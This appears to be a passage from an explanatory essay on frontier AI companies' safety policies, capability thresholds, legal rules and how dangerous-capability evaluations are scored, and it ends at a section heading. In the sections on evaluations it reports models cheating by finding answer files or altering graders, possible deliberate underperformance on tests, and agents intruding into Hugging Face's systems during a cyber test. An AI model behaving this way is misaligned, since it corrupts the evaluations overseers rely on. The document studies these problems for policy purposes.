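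In its policy on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry than it promises to take itself. If a model can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop such a weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly strong enough to keep out the hackers of hostile states.

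Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold.

The pause commitment always had exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second extended this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still worry that removing the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

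Some duties to delay remain, but they now depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. "Highly capable" means over the policy's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic said in November 2026 it had met this threshold. The second duty applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can already make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their safeguards. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic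 could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all about to have highly capable models. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. The first duty doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the careless rival. Anthropic would say that stopping alone achieves least in this situation. Now suppose that the second rival also has excellent safeguards but keeps the details secret. The industry then meets the condition for the second duty, but Anthropic lacks strong evidence of this and is allowed to carry on. The commitment thus requires a reliable report on other companies' models and safeguards as well as Anthropic's own, and those companies control most of the information about theirs. Anthropic concedes that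 it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a report on the risks of its models, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, but they came to think the new version better than leaving in place a promise that the company would not have honoured. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Such a report may be easier to write honestly because less depends on it, but Anthropic could report an unacceptably high risk and still decide to go ahead.

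In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it may also pause when the policy doesn't require it to. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### The same ability under different policies

In April 2026, two models with similar abilities led to different outcomes under their developers' policies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which triggered safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10, but Anterola and colleagues explain that this triggered no duty under the RSP, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely, but without a threshold, more testing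 would not have triggered a duty either.

A 2025 version of the RSP listed such attacks as a capability that might pose serious risks but did not yet set a threshold. The February 2026 rewrite removed the category without explanation, and the July version doesn't restore it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Even policies that cover the same danger can be hard to compare. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm at a severe scale. A model could meet the first threshold but not the second, for example if few attackers could access it.

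Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that companies could exceed but not undercut. For misuse, they translate each threshold into expected harm per year. For one kind of attack this is

H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between H with the model and H without it, added up over every kind of attack. A further factor, set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, accounts for the conditions of release. It is lower if only vetted customers have access and can be higher if anyone can download and modify the model.

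Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $2.25 billion, so the model adds $1.25 billion. If restricting the model to vetted customers gives a release factor of 0.2, the added harm falls to $250 million. Under a $1 billion limit on added harm, the developer could release the model to those customers but not to the public, although its score on any test would be the same either way.

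This comes closer to measuring the danger than a score does, but the rule then depends on several reports instead of one. The paper's success rates and release factors are illustrative assumptions. It puts the world's annual losses from cybercrime, before any contribution from AI, at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, victims in the United States reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any figure. A company could try to avoid a limit stated in dollars by adjusting any of these assumptions.

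### What the law adds

Two US state laws define catastrophic risk but set no capability score at which a developer must stop. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in 2027. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

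This makes a dishonest report illegal, which a company policy can't do. But developers still choose the thresholds, and the penalty is small. In the earlier example, a falsely low score that avoided a 60-day delay was worth $600 million to the developer. The law may also bind a company to a different document from the one the public knows. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, so the RSP itself remains voluntary, by Anthropic's description.

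The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Developers who sign the code define tiers of risk, at least partly in terms of what a model can do, and state in advance which tiers they would accept. They must not put a model on the market if they find its risks unacceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also run its own evaluations and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission therefore need not treat the developer's report as final, though it still needs the staff and tests to challenge it.

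The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves.

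Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive made a more demanding proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training would require someone to establish the danger first, whereas the waiting period would require only a finding that one model is much stronger than another. Comparing two models on the same tests is easier than estimating how close either is to a catastrophe, although "much stronger" would still need a definition that a developer could not evade by argument.

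### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers have also used training compute as a trigger, which requires no capability test. Under the AI Act, the authorities presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26.

A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model, times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about

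6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

operations. That puts it just over the European line and far below the Californian one. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, when there is no model to test. The total doesn't depend on how skilfully anyone prompts the model, and an auditor can compare it with the records of the data centre. A developer could still misreport it, but would have to hide a large bill for chips and electricity.

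The total doesn't reflect how efficiently the developer used the computation. Anthropic, explaining how it measures the pace of progress, gives an example in which training methods become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, if a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one could be trained with 4 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold, and with about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below Europe's as well.

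Developers can also improve a model without much more training. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning were producing new capabilities with less training than before. Conversely, a model can pass a compute threshold without being able to do anything dangerous.

Compute is therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding what to do with it. Anthropic used it this way in the 2024 version of the RSP, which called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements. The start of a training run could serve the same purpose. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of a certain kind. This duty would apply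 whether or not a test had found anything alarming, but someone would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough.

### Contracts that depend on capability

The best-known private contract with a capability trigger, between Microsoft and OpenAI, concerned money rather than safety. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Some of those rights were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

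OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI because it would then owe Microsoft less. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI's payments would continue until the panel verified one, and Microsoft would keep its rights to certain research until then or until 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 they amended the agreement again to tie the payments to a date instead of a judgement about capability, so the payments would run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

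A panel like this would be less useful for safety. This one was designed to stop a company from declaring a capability too soon, and it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration. A developer under a safety commitment is more likely to declare too late, because a declaration brings costs and delays. A panel that could only check declarations would never examine a model the developer had chosen not to mention, so it would need the power to open an inquiry itself.

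Some contracts pay out automatically on a measure of AI performance. Polymarket has offered bets on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of a month, and has settled them by a public leaderboard. Visitors to the leaderboard's website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into a score. Everyone can see the result, and the contract specifies which ranking counts and when, so there is much less to argue about than there was over the bet on Ukraine's minerals deal. The terms can be this precise because visitors' preferences are easier to measure than what a model can do. A model that visitors rank tenth could still be the best at breaking into a network.

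## How a capability score is produced and how wrong it can be

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network attack called The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Turning a concern about cyberattacks into a score like these takes a series of choices, most of which can raise or lower the score.

### From a threat to a score

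An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI model and how. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), evaluators then usually design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, try to get the model to do them, and trigger some action if it succeeds. If the threat model omits a danger, nobody tests for it, and a rule that depends on test results will have the same effect as if the model had scored zero.

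The next step is choosing a proxy task. AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI then moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts. Short puzzles tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a real attack is a long chain of steps. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 95 percent of the time will complete a chain of 32 steps only 19 percent of the time.

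The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The simulated company is small and weakly defended, and AISI built an attack route into its network, so an attack is more likely to succeed than it would be against a well-run company.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out a model's best performance. Cutting back on almost any of these lowers the score. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens, and The Decoder reports that their performance was still improving at that limit. A small token budget can also hide differences between models. A chart described by The Decoder shows older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early, while the newest ones climb steeply after the first million tokens. If AISI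 had stopped at one million tokens to save money, it would have missed much of the newest models' improvement over older ones.

An evaluator then has to grade the attempts and combine the grades. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps. The evaluator could use the same ten runs to report 30 percent for complete takeovers, 69 percent for steps completed, or 100 percent for the best attempt. The appropriate figure depends on the threat model. An attacker who needs control of the whole network gains little from reaching step 18, but one who wants to steal files may already have found them by then.

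A score for solving a task "at least once" also rises with the number of attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's account of the model that OpenAI released in September, contains both kinds of figure. The model averaged 59 percent on a set of long attack scenarios and solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. A reader who put the 59 percent beside the 91 percent would be comparing two ways of counting as well as two sets of tasks.

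Irregular's results also show that people find it hard to judge what a model will find difficult. On a third set of tasks, which required finding unknown flaws in real products, Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges labelled easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. A threshold of half the medium challenges would have been harder for this model to reach than a threshold of half the hard ones.

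Last, someone compares the score with a threshold. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but the company in The Last Ones was not that well defended. Anterola and colleagues regard the exercise as the best public stand-in for the abilities that such thresholds describe, but warn that it doesn't directly estimate how often a real attack would succeed. Cautious readers will discount the model's failures because real attackers have more time and money, while sceptical readers will discount its successes because real networks have better defences.

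### What a failed test leaves open

Evaluators learn more from a model's success on these tests than from its failure. Breaking into a system proves that the model can do it, whatever later experiments find, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the evaluators' prompts, tools and budget.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks in a test of whether a model could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. Another group then ran the same model in a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. It succeeded on 71 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each and on all of them with several. If a threshold had been set at 50 percent, the first result would have suggested a comfortable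 margin of safety, yet the model passed that threshold without any further training.

A pass can also be misleading. The invented model that had memorised forty leaked answers passed its test without having the ability. But an evaluator can check a pass by looking for leaks, repeating the test with fresh questions and reading through what the model did. Evaluators have no comparable way to check a failure, because nobody has a list of all the prompts and tools that might have worked.

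Newer models' capabilities may be easier to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that systems trained to act as agents might depend less on elaborate scaffolds, though they thought this very uncertain. Some of the most recent models build or repair their own tools during a test, which supports the idea. But a score can still be too low if evaluators cut an attempt short or the model deliberately underperforms.

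### Ten attempts

Even with perfect elicitation, ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

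If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, standard statistics give a range of true success rates compatible with each result.

| Model on The Last Ones | Successes | 95 percent exact interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56 percent |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |

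The upper limit for GPT-5.5 is the success rate p at which a model would have only a 2.5 percent chance of doing this badly, meaning two successes or fewer:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8 = 0.025

This gives p = 0.556. The lower limit is the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5 percent chance of doing this well. The score of 2 is also uncertain because sources disagree about it. Anterola and colleagues give GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives 3 of 10 for the same exercise.

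The intervals for 2 and 6 successes overlap between 26 and 56 percent. Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the results is better. If the models had the same ability and achieved eight successes between them, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur about 17 percent of the time. The newer Mythos is probably better than GPT-5.5 at this exercise, but ten attempts each are weak evidence.

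Suppose a commitment requires new safeguards when a model succeeds in at least 7 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would reach that threshold about 38 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 70 percent would miss it about 35 percent of the time. Repeating the ten attempts could therefore change whether the safeguards are required, even if the model hasn't changed.

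More attempts reduce this error considerably. If the trigger were 70 successes in 100 attempts, the model with a 60 percent success rate would reach it only about 1 time in 40. This is probably the easiest error to reduce for tests that a computer can run and grade by itself.

A run of failures is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it looks, particularly if attackers can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts will fail every attempt in a test of ten about 60 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 50 attempts with that model has a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

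These calculations account only for chance. If AISI ran The Last Ones a million times, it would learn almost exactly how often a model takes over that simulated company, but nothing about whether other companies resemble it.

### Measuring capability in hours

A score of 60 percent on one test can't be compared with 60 percent on another, and developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy for their models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale, METR's time horizon, that could stay in use as tests are replaced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

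To calculate it, METR hires skilled people to attempt a range of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Evaluators try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. They fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

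Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 8 hours and b = 0.7 would have an 89 percent chance of success on a one-hour task, which is three halvings shorter than its horizon, and an 80 percent chance on a task of about two hours.

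The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, or guarantee that it will succeed at half of all jobs of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating an attempt would help with the mixed tasks but probably not with those it always failed.

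The choice of 50 percent also matters for safety. An attacker who can try many times may need a success rate of only 5 percent, which corresponds to tasks of about 150 hours on the invented model's curve. Someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it may need 99 percent. METR (2026) estimates in a note that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If errors made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

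By early 2026 the best models were succeeding on most of METR's tasks, and the estimates became much less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No one could have said with any confidence whether that model had triggered a commitment set at 24 hours. When METR added an early version of the stronger Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

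The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. Horizons take about a year to grow that much at METR's estimate of the pace since 2024. But that estimate also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026), which raised the implied growth per year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

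The score also depends on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, examined the times people took to complete the tasks. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look easier than it is. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike leaves their rate of improvement almost unchanged.

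These measurements would therefore support a commitment based on the rate of progress better than one based on a number of hours. But rapid progress doesn't establish that the latest model is dangerous, and a model could be dangerous even if progress had been slow.

### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still show that a model has reached a threshold within the test's range, but not how far beyond it the model is. If two models both score 100 percent, one may be far more capable than the other.

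Astra scored 100 percent on a test of attacks for known software flaws. It scored 39 percent when OpenAI rebuilt the test with more recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen many of the old answers in training, in which case 100 percent overstated what it could do. Or the new flaws may have been harder, in which case both scores may be accurate. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

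Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because they require tasks that take people days or weeks. Each task costs more to write, and so does finding experts who will spend weeks on it to measure how long people take. Cotra notes that METR has fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often has to guess how long people would need for them. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which most need measuring.

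In November, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models continued to improve quickly on coding and other work that a program can check.

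Open-ended tasks are harder to saturate and closer to researchers' daily work. But a computer can't grade them, so using them to make the proxy more realistic adds another human opinion to the report. The score depends on the taste of a few judges, and different judges might have found some of the proposed evaluations useful.

AI can perform very differently in real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies with METR-style horizons that he extrapolated from an index combining many benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the influential charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. His comparison is good evidence that horizons should not be read as forecasts of performance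 on ordinary office work, which is full of unclear instructions and missing context. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where a computer can often check whether each step worked.

### Runs in which the model cheats

A model may pass a task without solving it, for instance by finding the answer file or altering the program that grades it. METR uses software and human reviewers to flag suspicious runs. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This review is partly why an evaluation that should take about a day of computing usually takes one to two weeks.

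How the evaluator scores runs in which the model cheated can decide whether the trigger takes effect. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in five attempts, cheats in three and fails in two. If the evaluator accepts every correct result, the score is 80 percent. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 50 percent. If the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, it is 5 of 7, or 71 percent. A trigger set at 70 percent would take effect under the first and third rules but not the second.

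Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring honest work, because a person who copied the answers wouldn't get credit either. When measuring a dangerous capability, it can make the score too low. A model that breaks into the grading program fails the exercise, even though the break-in demonstrates hacking ability. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, the intrusion was more important to know about than their test score.

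### The result from Zero Energy

AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, shows how much a test's conditions affect what its score means. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planted attack route.

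OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

Luck does not plausibly explain these scores. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate is about 74 to 100 percent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs. This is reasonable when the equipment breaks down, but it would inflate a score if the model had got stuck.

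According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), evaluators had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. Disabling them was right for testing against a threshold based on what a model is able to do, since safeguards can only hide an ability, but it would be wrong for estimating how much harm the public versions will cause.

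Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Both conditions made the task easier. During a 15-hour attack, an alert team would have had many chances to notice the intruder and shut it out. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge because it depends on how much of the attack the extra access let the model skip. Rerunning the test with the error corrected would measure that effect directly.

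AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its Critical level. The definition of that level includes novel attacks on well-defended targets, and the range resembles such targets much more closely than a set of puzzles does. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The result is strong evidence that they can defeat good defences when nobody is there to respond. The range had no defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the models could do the same with defenders present.

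### Testing people instead of models

Some thresholds refer to what a person could do with a model's help. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, concerns people with basic technical training. A model's own score on such work is at best indirect evidence of what these people could do with its help, because they may not know what to ask, may misunderstand a correct answer or may lack the manual skill to follow it.

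A human uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

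A trial like this is better evidence about novices than any set of written questions, because a model could do very well on questions about laboratory technique and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. But a trial can find no significant difference even when the model does help. Suppose a trial has two groups of about 76 people, and 20 percent of those without the model succeed. If the model doubled that to 40 percent, the trial would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the model raised it only to 30 percent, the chance would be about 30 percent. The trial would therefore usually miss a 50 percent increase in the number of amateurs who can carry out a dangerous procedure, which would matter a great deal.

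Trials are also slow. This study was published about seven months after the models it tested, and developers had released stronger ones by then. A commitment would have to either wait for a trial of each new model, which would delay every release, or apply the last trial's result to a model it didn't test. Like any failed test, the trial is also weak evidence about what people with more skill or better instructions could do with the model.

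### Can evaluations show that a model is safe?

Barnett and Thiergart, who were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree with the critic in the 2023 debate that tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety, at least under the current approach. They extend the argument to buffers, which work only if a milder, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. The two abilities might appear together if the same advance causes them, or the gap between them might be shorter than the time between tests.

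Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators could, in principle, rule out misuse by criminals without finding everything a model can do. The evaluators would only need to be better than the criminals at getting it to do harmful things. This is possible if they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards while everyone else has only monitored access. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or its developer releases it for download, because attackers can then do the same. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but might not match a hostile state. They also considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a model could do.

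Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, proposed requiring developers who use such imperfect tests to state the assumptions behind their safety claims and defend them to outside experts. For a model that failed Zero Energy, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the developer would have to argue that the range is no harder than the attacks it represents, that criminals could not elicit much more capability than AISI did, and that the threat model did not omit an easier method of attack. Experts could then dispute each of these claims, which they cannot do when given only a score of zero.

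Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a test reveals an unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions. They think the assumptions could be justifiable for misuse. But they know of no way to justify the assumption that testing brought out everything an AI system could do when acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Their rule makes evaluations usable, but it would also require a developer to stop even if its model showed no autonomous danger in any test, which many potential supporters may not have noticed.

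## How a developer can influence the result

If a positive finding would delay a product by months, the company that runs the test is better off with a negative one. It can often get one without falsifying anything. Its staff choose the tasks, the prompts, the number of attempts and the version of the model, and its executives decide what the results mean. If each choice leans slightly towards a negative finding, the company can conclude that a dangerous model is below the threshold.

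### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its RSP released in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views rather than the company's, he describes how the earlier policy affected the people assessing Anthropic's models.

Most people understood the earlier policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model reached the next thresholds for weapons or automated AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds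 could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since it doesn't make his employer look good, although it also supports a change he had wanted for a year. It is weaker evidence that nobody gave in to the pressure, because he advised on the process he is judging.

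He also thought that declaring a threshold crossed would do the public little good. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping amateurs build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such unclear evidence would sacrifice a lot, and the evidence might not persuade anyone else to stop.

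The May 2025 decision also shows that a developer can act against this incentive. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard without being sure the model needed it. But Anthropic could meet that standard and keep selling the model. The temptation to find a model safe should be much stronger when the alternative is a pause of several years.

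Karnofsky's remedy was to replace the commitment to pause with the new risk reports and safety goals, so that an alarming finding would have milder consequences for the developer. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will motivate staff to meet the goals.

If a finding has no automatic consequence, a developer has one less reason to understate a risk. Some pressure remains, because an alarming report could still frighten customers or attract regulators. Without an automatic consequence, the finding is also less useful as a trigger.

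### Whether the old promise bound anyone

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic had broken a promise. Employees had told him more than a dozen times, he said, that the RSP bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. In Habryka's view, it never had, because if Anthropic's leaders can rewrite the policy whenever they think a pause is unwise, a pause really depends on their judgment at the time. He compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then edits its privacy policy and shares them.

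Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, answered that he had been defending the narrower claim that the policy's text made clear when Anthropic would pause. That claim was compatible with the company later changing the text. Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions. He had begun pushing for this revision in February 2025, and because it took a year of effort, he did not think Anthropic could "revise anytime". He also said that getting one company to pause while others continued had never been a core goal.

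Habryka is right about the pause, which Anthropic removed from the policy before having to carry it out. But the policy did influence work that the company could manage. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Habryka doubts that this resistance would do much to stop a serious attacker. Even if he is right, researchers and product teams changed their plans because of a document that their employer could rewrite, though it constrained the company least where compliance was most burdensome.

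### Choosing the effort, the test and the model

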